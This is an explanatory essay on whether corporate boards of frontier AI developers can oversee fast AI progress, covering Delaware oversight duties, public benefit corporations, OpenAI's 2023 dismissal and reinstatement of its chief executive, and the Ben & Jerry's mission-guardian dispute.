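# Can corporate governance and board transparency keep pace with AI development?

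## What boards are for, and why fast AI development strains them

Corporate governance is the set of rules and offices through which shareholders, directors and executives control a company. In most American companies, the shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints and supervises a chief executive, and the executives run the business. Companies that build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, use the same basic structure, and some have added to it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit foundation still holds powers over the business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the right to elect directors to a trust with no financial stake. The founders of both companies wanted somebody other than investors to be able to put safety or the public interest ahead of profit.

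Transparency requires engineers who find a model's dangers to tell the directors who can act on them, and the company to share some of that information with regulators, shareholders and the public. Either process can be too slow for a technology whose leading products change every few weeks.

### What a board does and what it can see

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) lists the main jobs of a startup's board: hiring and firing senior managers; approving budgets, pay and stock options; and advising on long-term decisions such as a sale of the company. Venture-capital investors usually ask for board seats when they invest, and because they often hold most of the votes, the board answers largely to them. A big listed company has more scattered owners, and most of its directors are outsiders with other jobs.

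Shareholders can vote directors out or sue them, and directors can dismiss the chief executive. But the chief executive commands the staff, knows the business, and may have enough support among employees and customers to make a lawful dismissal hard to carry through. In 2025, three directors of the Demoulas supermarket company suspended their chief executive while a law firm investigated, after hearing rumours that his lieutenants were preparing an employee walkout and a customer boycott. According to the opinion published by the Delaware Courts, he responded through intermediaries with a social-media campaign against the directors, which included a website giving their personal contact details, and death threats followed. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, but pressure from staff and investors brought him back within a week.

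Directors' access to information is weaker still. They rely on papers that management prepares rather than running tests or reading system logs themselves, so the people whose work the board judges also choose most of the evidence. In an AI company, the evidence of danger is in evaluation results, incident records and conversations among researchers. Even when it reaches a director, they may need a specialist's help to understand it.

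Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and Delaware law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic. Directors there owe fiduciary duties, which Aronstam and Ross (2010) summarise as a duty of care, to act on adequate information, and a duty of loyalty, to act only in the best interests of the corporation and its shareholders. Under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess independent directors who acted in good faith and followed a sensible process, even if their decision turned out badly. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* distinguishes the standard of conduct (what directors ought to do) from the standard of review (the test a court applies afterwards). A board can therefore fall well short of good oversight without anyone being able to win a lawsuit over it.

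### The duty of oversight

Directors' duty to monitor their company bears directly on dangerous technology. In *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a health-care company, Delaware's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, reasoned that directors must make some effort to learn what is going wrong inside their company. Later decisions developed this into a two-part duty. Directors must try to set up a system that reports central risks to them, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings.

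For years the duty had few practical consequences, because a plaintiff had to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their jobs or ignored red flags (Goodwin, *The Caremark Chimera*, 2019). Then in June 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court decided *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The defendants were directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice-cream maker. In early 2015 Blue Bell had an outbreak of listeria, a food-borne bacterium, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*.

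The court was concerned that food safety information had stopped with managers. They had test results showing listeria in some plants, but the minutes of board meetings showed no discussion of them, according to Skadden's (2019) report on the opinion. Managers briefed the board on "operational issues" and decided for themselves whether to cover food safety. According to a commentary on JD Supra, the court reasoned that the duty of oversight would be an illusion if reporting at management's discretion were enough for a risk so central to the business. Blue Bell's nominal compliance with food regulations did not help the directors either, because the court held that it did not imply any system of monitoring at board level, in a passage quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019).

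The ruling let the lawsuit go ahead without establishing that the directors had breached their duty. It gave lawyers a reason to ask every board which risks are "mission critical" and how directors learn about them. Lawyers soon asked technology companies the same questions, as in Hunton's *Board Oversight of Privacy and Cybersecurity Risk*.

Suppose an AI company's safety team finds, during testing, that an unreleased model can break into outside computer networks without human help. The team tells the head of research, who does not tell the board. The directors' papers cover revenue, hiring and computing costs, and no rule requires anyone to send them test results. If the model later does serious damage and the company's value falls, a stockholder could argue, as in *Marchand*, that the directors never tried to set up a way for reports about the company's most central risk to reach them.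 If the directors had received the report and knowingly failed to act on it, the claim would instead be that they ignored a warning. But if they read the report, questioned the safety team, commissioned an outside test and then approved the release, the business judgment rule would probably protect them even if the decision proved badly wrong, because the duty requires directors to pay attention to the risk but leaves the decision to them.

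It is uncertain how far the analogy reaches. The court in *Marchand* referred to a "compliance issue", and ice-cream makers work under detailed food-safety law. A model's dangerous capability is a compliance issue only where some law addresses it, which is one reason the recent laws on disclosing safety practices may matter inside the boardroom as well as outside. The remedy also comes late, because stockholders sue after the harm, usually to recover the company's losses rather than the victims'. For an AI company, the doctrine will have most of its effect before any harm occurs, when cautious lawyers tell directors to ask for reports and record the discussion in the minutes.

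### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), a type of for-profit company. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter requires a PBC's board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. For an AI developer, that benefit might be the safe development of the technology.

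The same chapter makes the duty hard to enforce. A director owes no duty to outsiders on account of their interest in the public benefit, so someone harmed by an AI model cannot sue the directors for balancing badly. Only stockholders can, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. In a private AI company worth $500 billion, 2% means $10 billion of stock, so listing on an exchange would let many more investors sue.

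If a stockholder gets that far, the test is lenient to directors. The law deems them to have met their fiduciary duties if their decision was informed and disinterested, and if some person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it. Owning stock in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest in striking the balance. At least every two years, the company must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted the public benefit, with objectives, standards and facts measured against them. It need not publish the statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

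Until 2026, no Delaware court had ruled in writing on what this balancing means when control of a PBC changes hands. In an ordinary company, directors who sell control must seek the highest price reasonably available, a rule known as *Revlon* after a 1986 case. On 29 July 2026, the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, a case about MPower Financing, a student-loan company that had run short of cash. A committee of independent directors hired its own advisers, checked the market for alternatives and approved a rescue by two existing lenders, whose combined share of the common stock could rise from about 25% to nearly 85%. Other stockholders sued, and the court dismissed the case. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, explain that the court found a duty to pursue price alone inconsistent with a statute that demands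 balancing. They add that the statute protected the committee because nobody disputed that its members were disinterested. The plaintiffs had challenged only the market check, not how the committee balanced the other interests. The court left open whether it might examine the balancing more closely in a later case.

Wachtell Lipton (2026) concluded that PBC directors "can and must" balance competing interests. The permission is firmer than the obligation, because a board now has good legal cover whether it turns down money for the sake of safety or takes the money after an orderly discussion. But either decision must be informed. The balancing duty therefore overlaps with the duty of oversight, since directors who never hear of a danger cannot show that they weighed it.

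### The argument that governance matters more as AI advances

If the law leaves directors so much freedom, a good deal depends on how they use it. Many people who work on AI policy think that more depends on it every year. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. As models become more capable, a single decision to train, use or release one can affect more people, and affect them more seriously.
2. People inside a company learn what its models can do before outsiders learn it, and understand it in more detail.
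3. Legislators and regulators need longer to write rules and hire staff than companies need to build new models.
4. So for some time after each advance, only insiders can act on what the company knows, and the outcome depends on which of them have authority and whether the knowledge reaches them.

The evidence on consequences is clearest in computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could discover software vulnerabilities on its own, and that selected partners were already using it to find and repair them ahead of a public release. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model appeared. The timing does not prove that the model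 caused the whole rise. Still, one company decided who would get such a tool first, and although defenders got it before attackers, a different decision could have given attackers the advantage.

Toner (2024), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that people inside the leading AI companies talk about AI differently from people outside them. Companies also use their strongest models internally before releasing them, so a test just before release comes too late to catch everything. After an incident in July 2026, Common Dreams quoted a commentator, Wildeford, who warned against "hoping AI companies volunteer useful safety information". The gap in knowledge affects boards too, because an outside director who attends a few meetings a year has knowledge closer to the public's than to the research staff's.

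Some of the evidence that law moves slowly comes from AI companies themselves. OpenAI acknowledged in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that government testers were examining models before the federal framework for such tests was complete. OpenAI has also proposed a federal regime with severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique of that proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that the most important requirements rely on evaluation methods, measurements and certified assessors that do not yet exist and would take years to build. Company law also changes slowly, but this may matter less. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns companies that adopt AI rather than those that develop it, describes the fiduciary duty to act in the company's best interests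 as old and slow-moving, yet broad enough to fit new circumstances.

The premises hold up reasonably well, and they support the claim that what boards and similar bodies do matters more than it used to. Whether these bodies do it well is a separate question, and the main objection to the argument starts there.

### The objection from self-governance

In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) concluded from their experience on the board that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They argued that if any company could have governed itself safely, it was OpenAI, which had a nonprofit in control and a board whose mandate was the mission. They thought self-governance had not worked there and that governments should start building effective rules immediately. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined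 the board after the 2023 crisis, rejected Toner and McCauley's account of events.

One disputed episode at one company is limited evidence for a general conclusion, but the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of why the result should recur. They coined the term "amoral drift" for the way public companies shed their social commitments. A bidder might offer a high price for a company's shares because he plans to drop a costly commitment. Each small shareholder might prefer the company to keep it, but sells, knowing that one vote will not decide the matter. Directors who want to stay in control anticipate such a bid and drop the commitment themselves.

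OpenAI and Anthropic tried to block that route by weakening ordinary shareholders. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they guarded against the wrong people. AI companies depend on scarce researchers, many of whom hold equity, and on large technology companies that supply money and computing power. The chapter calls these groups "superstakeholders". They gain from profit much as shareholders do, and they can do great damage by leaving. A board's formal independence from investors does not protect it from them.

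The other half of the objection is that talk of good governance delays regulation, and this has happened. Lawfare recorded that OpenAI and others in Silicon Valley responded to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, by arguing for self-regulation or for waiting for Congress. It also recorded that the governor vetoed the bill in 2024 partly because of such arguments. The companies' public position has since shifted. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development required "more than voluntary commitments", and asked for mandatory national rules. But a company can favour regulation in general and still resist each bill, so the shift weakens the charge of delay but doesn't refute it.

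Defenders of internal governance reply that regulators depend on it. A law on reporting incidents has no effect unless someone inside the company notices an incident, keeps the logs, judges it serious and passes the news on. Outside auditors rely largely on the models, documents and staff that the company lets them see. Blue Bell shows how little formal rules achieve without internal oversight, since it could claim nominal compliance with food regulations while its directors knew nothing of the positive tests. *Lawfare*'s contributors accept that OpenAI's nonprofit board failed, but conclude that companies should keep the people responsible for safety and do more to insulate them from the profit motive and the company hierarchy. Fan and Nguyen would do this through the law, by requiring AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

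Toner and McCauley seem right that self-governance is not enough on its own. Their case is much weaker against the view that boards matter, because the regulation they want would draw on the same internal reports that a good board needs. If a company fails to record a danger, its directors and its regulator will probably both miss it.

### Weeks against quarters

Boards already depended on management before AI developers began to release new models every few weeks. The faster pace shortens the time a report stays useful. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single Capabilities Index and has counted how often a new model took first place. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the first of 17 new leaders through June 2026. Those 17 stayed in first place for a median of about seven weeks, and the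 longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

Boards of large companies commonly meet about once a quarter, timed to their financial results, and call extra meetings for urgent business. At Epoch's median pace, the lead changes hands almost twice between regular meetings. A PBC may go two years between statements on its public benefit, and in that time the lead would change hands about fifteen times.

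The count overstates the turmoil in some ways. Epoch treats any rise in the estimated score as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error. Under a stricter rule, several of the leads would last moderately longer. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a more dangerous model. The lead also passes among several companies, while a director oversees only one.

But single companies release models at much the same pace, according to the dates in Epoch's table. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, and its next three main models followed after gaps of eight, four and seven weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 ten weeks later, Opus 4.8 six weeks after that, and Claude Fable 5 within another twelve days. An OpenAI board that met in mid-January and mid-April 2026 would have seen two new models released between meetings.

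The small steps also add up. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models improved by about 8 index points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. At the later rate, a typical seven-week lead amounts to about two points, which is too small a difference for a director to learn anything from. But between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, the best score rose by more than 11 points, from 150 to 161. Directors who had carefully studied the earlier model's safety tests would have known rather little about the later model.

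A board that meets quarterly can still learn of problems and act on them between meetings. Directors can meet by video at a few hours' notice, delegate the work to a small committee, or approve rules in advance that stop a release when a test crosses some threshold. Each of these methods relies on someone lower in the company to recognise the danger and either raise the alarm or apply the rule. The delay that matters is the time between staff discovering a danger and someone with authority hearing about it, which can be an hour even if the board meets quarterly, or several months even if it meets every week.

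### Four questions for each case

Boards can fail in quite different ways. The directors of Blue Bell did not know of the danger. Other overseers hear of it after the harm, or hear in time and lack the power to intervene, or have the power and leave it alone. The remedies differ accordingly, since a better reporting line does nothing for a committee that cannot stop a release. It helps to put the same questions to every case, whether the overseers are directors, trustees or members of a committee:

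1. What did the overseers know? Minutes, reports and sworn testimony are the best evidence. A company's general assurance that it "informed the board" is weak evidence, because it leaves out what the board heard.
2. When did they know it? The useful comparison is with the date of the event, the date when staff discovered it and the date when the company told those affected or the public.
3. What could they do? Charters and contracts set out the formal powers. The practical ones also depend on employees, investors and suppliers, who may refuse to go along.
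4. What did they do? Overseers may halt a release, demand changes, approve it with reasons or take no action, and a considered approval deserves a different judgment from silence.

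## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the legal right to do so, and no investor could vote them out. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board.

### A board without shareholders

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. When its research needed more capital, it created for-profit subsidiaries that could sell equity to investors and grant it to employees, while the nonprofit's board kept control of the whole group. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors owe their duties to its charitable purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that in Delaware, usually only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those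 duties.

When OpenAI announced a limit on investors' returns in 2019, it said that each investor would negotiate a cap in advance and that any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap could be as high as 100 times the investment. Microsoft put in $13 billion, so at that multiple it could have earned $1.3 trillion before reaching the cap. The voting rules offered more protection. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the business, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

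By November 2023 the board had six members, according to *Non-profit motives*, an article from the week of the crisis. Three were founders who worked at the company: Altman; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Adding or removing a director required a majority, or four votes, so the outsiders could remove Altman only if one of the founders joined them.

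OpenAI's board was a mission guardian, a body outside investors' control that can override them to protect a company's stated mission. Such a body can err by doing too much or too little. OpenAI's directors took the strongest step open to them by dismissing the chief executive.

### From Friday to Tuesday

Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, which covers his later testimony. In the autumn of 2023, after weeks of discussing with three fellow directors whether Altman and Brockman were fit to run the company, he sent them secret memos, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 investigation in *The New Yorker* (ephektikoi reproduced its opening in *Link*). *OpenAI #16*, thezvi's commentary on the investigation, reports that Sutskever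 gathered some seventy pages of messages from the company's internal chat and set his own messages to disappear because he feared Altman.

On the Friday, the directors said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (OpenAI, 2023). They gave no example. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and predicted a "seamless transition". Brockman lost the chair of the board but was to keep his job. He resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023). Three senior researchers were also leaving, according to SiliconANGLE (2023), including Aleksander Madry, who led a team evaluating potential risks from AI.

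Altman went home to San Francisco and set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile". He later told the *New Yorker* reporters that his phone records showed more than twelve hours of calls a day. Investors pressed the board to bring him back. Within two days the directors had replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. During those days Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she answered, "Sam this is very bad". Fortune (2026) describes the exchange as part of the evidence in a later trial.

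On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group. OpenAI employees then wrote to the board that they might resign and join them, and would do so "imminently" unless every director stepped down. They added that Microsoft had promised a place to everyone, according to the letter's text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), could not confirm that all the signatures it saw came from staff. The Guardian reported that Murati and Sutskever both signed. Sutskever was in effect calling for his own removal from the board, whose other three members still refused to step down.

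On the Tuesday, the directors agreed to bring Altman back as chief executive. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a technology executive, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to keep his seat. In a message to staff that OpenAI published, Altman wrote that the company had lost no employees or customers. The three researchers had already come back. Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to board meetings, which it later gave up because of antitrust concerns. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

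### Why the power to dismiss was not enough

*Amoral Drift* attributes the reversal to what it calls "superstakeholders", in this case OpenAI's employees and Microsoft. The chapter presents this as informed speculation, since outsiders may never learn everything that passed between the parties, but the incentives it describes are fairly well documented.

Employees held equity that they had rarely had a chance to sell. A sale was in preparation when the board dismissed Altman, and outside buyers began to pull out and to consider valuing the company's shares at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. If the number of shares had stayed the same, an employee with $1 million of equity at the earlier valuation would have held about $2.8 million at the later one. The dismissal put that gain at risk for nearly all employees.

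Staff who believed their shares were already heading for zero had little to lose by leaving, so their threat may not have been a bluff, even though carrying it out would also have destroyed their equity. They also had other employers to go to. Besides Microsoft, the software company Salesforce was trying to hire them, as *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* (Jones, 2023) reported on the day of the letter. Money need not have been the main motive. Some employees may have signed because they admired Altman, others to save the share sale, and others to avoid being among the last 23 holdouts.

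Microsoft's position was stronger still, because it supplied OpenAI's computers. Much of its investment probably took the form of credits for its cloud service, which OpenAI could not spend with another supplier. Altman had told an interviewer in June 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers. The published accounts do not show that Microsoft threatened to do so. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman, and its job offers meant that the employees who had threatened in their letter to leave had somewhere to go. Microsoft also had reason to want a quick settlement, because its share price had fallen on news of the dismissal. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, Microsoft signalled that it would not oppose Altman's return.

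The financial investors had the least legal power and no vote over the directors, but they could still do harm because they could refuse to buy the employees' shares. Each doubt they raised about the company therefore gave staff another reason to revolt.

According to the employees' letter, the directors told the company's leaders that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". This position is coherent for a charity's board, because its duty is to the charity's purpose and the business is only a means to it. By Monday, however, it no longer fitted the choice the directors faced. If 700 employees moved to Microsoft, the board would give up control of their research without stopping it, because they would continue much the same work in a shareholder-owned company with no nonprofit above it.

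### The cost of silence

The directors might have kept more support if they had explained the dismissal. Nadella testified in 2026 that he "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candour, and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. Employees had even less information. They knew Altman, but most had never worked with the outside directors, and the only charge they could read was one general sentence.

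The board had reasons for saying little. Its evidence came from Altman's colleagues, at least one of whom was afraid of him, and a detailed statement could have identified them. The directors were also under legal pressure. Robison (2023) reported in *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* that Toner said soon afterwards that a company lawyer had tried to intimidate her. The directors also had not carried out an investigation that they could publish.

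The directors caused that last problem themselves. Unlike the Demoulas directors, who began with a suspension, OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, and a law firm came in three weeks later, working for a new board. A suspension might have provoked the same revolt, as it nearly did at Demoulas. But it would have given staff and investors a process to wait for, and the complaints would have been tested before the people who made them changed sides. Once Sutskever and Murati had signed the letter, the remaining directors could hardly call on them as witnesses.

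### The law firm's review

In December 2023 Taylor and Summers, acting as a special committee of the board, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine what had happened. Its lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. They reported in March 2024, and OpenAI published a summary but not the report itself.

According to the summary, the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors and customers. WilmerHale concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The lawyers criticised the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman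 a chance to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

WilmerHale had better access than anyone else to the documents and to both sides, so it could establish what the directors believed and wrote at the time. The public has seen only the findings that the special committee chose to release. Both members of that committee got their board seats through the settlement that brought Altman back. They had an interest in a stable company under him, although nothing public shows that they interfered with the lawyers' work.

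WilmerHale also found that the board's statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" its decision and reasons, so the directors did act because they thought Altman was not candid. The summary does not settle whether they were right about him. The finding on product safety concerns the directors' motives, not whether OpenAI's products were safe. Taylor told reporters that the matter was "simply a breakdown in trust" (quoted in OODA Loop, 2024). But when a board depends on its chief executive for its knowledge of safety, trust in what he reports can hardly be separate from safety. Sutskever told another director that he did not think Altman should "have his finger on the button".

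### What the former directors say they were not told

Toner gave the most specific account in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* lists her other charges. She said Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company, and had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said executives had told the directors that they could not trust him and had accused him of "psychological abuse".

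Altman and Toner had also quarrelled over a paper she co-wrote, which praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot and reflected somewhat poorly on OpenAI. According to press accounts that The Decoder summarises, Altman met directors one by one to try to get her off the board and misled them about what the others thought. If these accounts are accurate, several directors could check his claims by comparing notes. Toner would also have had a personal reason to want him gone, so her statements deserve some caution.

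Toner has since given a similar but milder explanation. In an interview with the Swiss broadcaster SRF, *Ex-Verwaltungsrätin von OpenAI Helen Toner über Folgen von KI*, she said the board did not get the information it needed to do its job and could not work with a chief executive it did not trust. She gave the ChatGPT launch as an example of how fast companies decide under competitive pressure. Failing to mention a launch out of haste is not deception, as deliberately hiding it would be, but it leaves directors just as uninformed.

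As a director, Toner is a good witness to what the board was and was not told. She cannot know first-hand why Altman left things out, or what managers said to each other when she was not there.

### Testimony under oath

More evidence about the dismissal came out in the spring of 2026 through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI who now owns a competitor. Musk had accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission, and the case went to trial in federal court in Oakland in April. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the dismissal to attack Altman's credibility. Jurors therefore heard about it mainly as evidence of his character.

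Murati testified by video that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She also said that he had at times deceived her, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. She saw this first-hand as a senior executive, but she was not on the board and could not say what it had heard. She had also signed the letter that helped bring him back, which she could have done while thinking him untruthful if she believed that losing him would be worse for the company.

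Sutskever confirmed that he had written a 52-page document on Altman's behaviour at the board's request. He and Murati had been discussing Altman's leadership "for a long time", CTech reported. He told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including building safe AGI, according to 93.5 The Lloyd. He was the best-placed witness, because he worked under Altman and sat on the board that judged him. He also held a financial stake in OpenAI, which gave him a reason to protect its chief executive, so his criticism is more credible. His testimony is less useful on the days after the dismissal, because he deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and did not at first know of the staff revolt or Microsoft's plans.

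Altman denied the central charge, telling the court "I was not trying to deceive the board" and speaking of "misunderstandings", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Only he knows what he intended, and he had more at stake in the answer than any other witness. He also called the dismissal an "incredible betrayal" and said that the directors had given him little justification, as Quartz (2026) reported. WilmerHale's findings support him on the lack of explanation.

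The accounts of the dismissal conflict less than the argument around them suggests. Everyone agrees that the directors had stopped trusting Altman. Two senior insiders have described under oath the kind of behaviour that Toner described, which makes it hard to explain the whole affair as a grudge or a misunderstanding. The public evidence does not include a documented case of Altman withholding information about a particular danger from the board. Toner's allegation about safety processes comes closest, but she has published few details. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, wrote three years after the dismissal that its causes were still in dispute.

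### A board that learned late

The board was partly responsible for the gaps in its directors' knowledge. Half of the 2023 board (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) were also managers at OpenAI when it launched ChatGPT, its best-known product, but the outside directors learned about the launch on Twitter. Apparently no rule required anyone to tell them, though the board had the authority to make one. In the terms of *Marchand*, the ice-cream case, reporting at OpenAI was at management's discretion.

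The delay over Altman himself was longer. Sutskever, a director throughout, had been worried for about a year before the vote, but he and the outside directors discussed the matter only in the last weeks. If they had known earlier, they could have tried smaller measures, such as requiring written notice of every launch, questioning the safety staff without Altman in the room, or ordering an outside inquiry while he stayed in office. None of those would have put the employees' shares at risk. By the time the outside directors had the evidence, they trusted Altman too little to negotiate with him, so dismissal was the only option left.

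The directors were just as badly informed about the people whose support they would need after the dismissal. They expected a smooth handover to Murati, but within three days she was calling for them to resign. A director who had talked regularly with staff, or with Microsoft, might have guessed that OpenAI's employees would not go along with the board.

OpenAI's new board fixed some of the company's governance problems in March 2024. It created an anonymous hotline for staff and contractors, tightened the conflict-of-interest policy and added committees, including one on the company's mission. These changes gave directors a better chance of hearing about problems early, but did not reduce the company's dependence on Microsoft's computers or the power of several hundred employees to leave together.

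## Ben & Jerry's and the debate over mission guardians

Two years before OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker known for its progressive politics, started a fight with the company's owner, Unilever. They lost, and by early 2026 all of them had left the board. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) treats this as the only earlier case of a mission guardian overriding investors and uses it to explain what went wrong at OpenAI. Fried, a Harvard law professor, discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes. The paper also relies heavily on Unilever's court filings, so its criticism of the directors warrants some caution.

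### A board that Unilever could not replace

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 Unilever, a consumer-goods conglomerate, bought it. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to a board it would not control.

Unilever filled two of the board's 11 seats, one with the chief executive it appointed. Independent directors held the other nine. They chose their own successors, and only a majority of them could ask for a colleague's removal. Unilever ran finance and operations, while the board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. The board could block any trademark licence that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. The mission could evolve but had to stay consistent with the company's historical concerns, such as sustainable farming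 and charity. The company's articles called the mission "nonpartisan".

The arrangement lasted two decades without an open conflict. The directors say that they objected in 2008 to a plan to close a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept it open.

### The decision on sales in Israel

Avi Zinger, an Israeli businessman, had made and sold Ben & Jerry's ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He sold it in Israel and in territories that Israel has controlled since 1967. From about 2014 activists pressed the directors to end sales in those territories, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan for this. Israeli law made a partial withdrawal difficult, because a company could not refuse to sell in some places under Israeli control while selling in others.

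On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, whose staff ran the website, had a sentence added saying that the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors told NBC that they had not agreed to that.

More than 30 American states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel. At least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and New York's fund alone held $111 million of the company's stock. Zinger also sued. Nelson Peltz, an investor who buys into struggling companies to change them, advised Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board.

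In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him the rights he needed to run the business himself, including the Hebrew trademarks. He no longer needed a licence that the directors could refuse. They had wanted to end sales of the ice cream in the territories, but he could now sell it there indefinitely. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble" because the guardians harmed investors and also brought about the opposite of what they thought their mission required.

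The directors sued Unilever in July 2022, settled in December, and sued again in November 2024 over how Unilever had carried out the settlement. In 2025 Unilever spun off its ice-cream brands into a separate company, Magnum. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which disqualified three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. Early in 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

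### How much of the damage the guardians caused

Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, but the company also published disappointing results that week. Its chief executive announced in September 2022 that he would retire, which Reuters blamed in its headline on a "GSK debacle" and the arrival of an activist investor. The ice-cream dispute cost Unilever money and took up management time, but the paper does not separate these effects from those of the company's other troubles.

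The reversal of the directors' aim is better documented, although they did win some concessions for their cause. In the December 2022 settlement, Unilever promised $5 million for human-rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. A later amendment promised $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy from or support Palestinian almond growers. The two promises total at least $25 million. An arbitrator later upheld Unilever's refusal to fund the first groups Mittal picked, and the directors alleged that Unilever had broken its promise to the growers. Fried and Reiter count these concessions as further costs the guardians imposed.

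Unlike the outside directors at OpenAI, the Ben & Jerry's directors did not lack information. The sales were public, and activists had been drawing attention to them for seven years. The directors did, however, overestimate their own power. They could refuse a licence, but in practice they could not stop Unilever from handing over the whole Israeli business, and their notice of non-renewal gave Unilever 17 months to arrange that.

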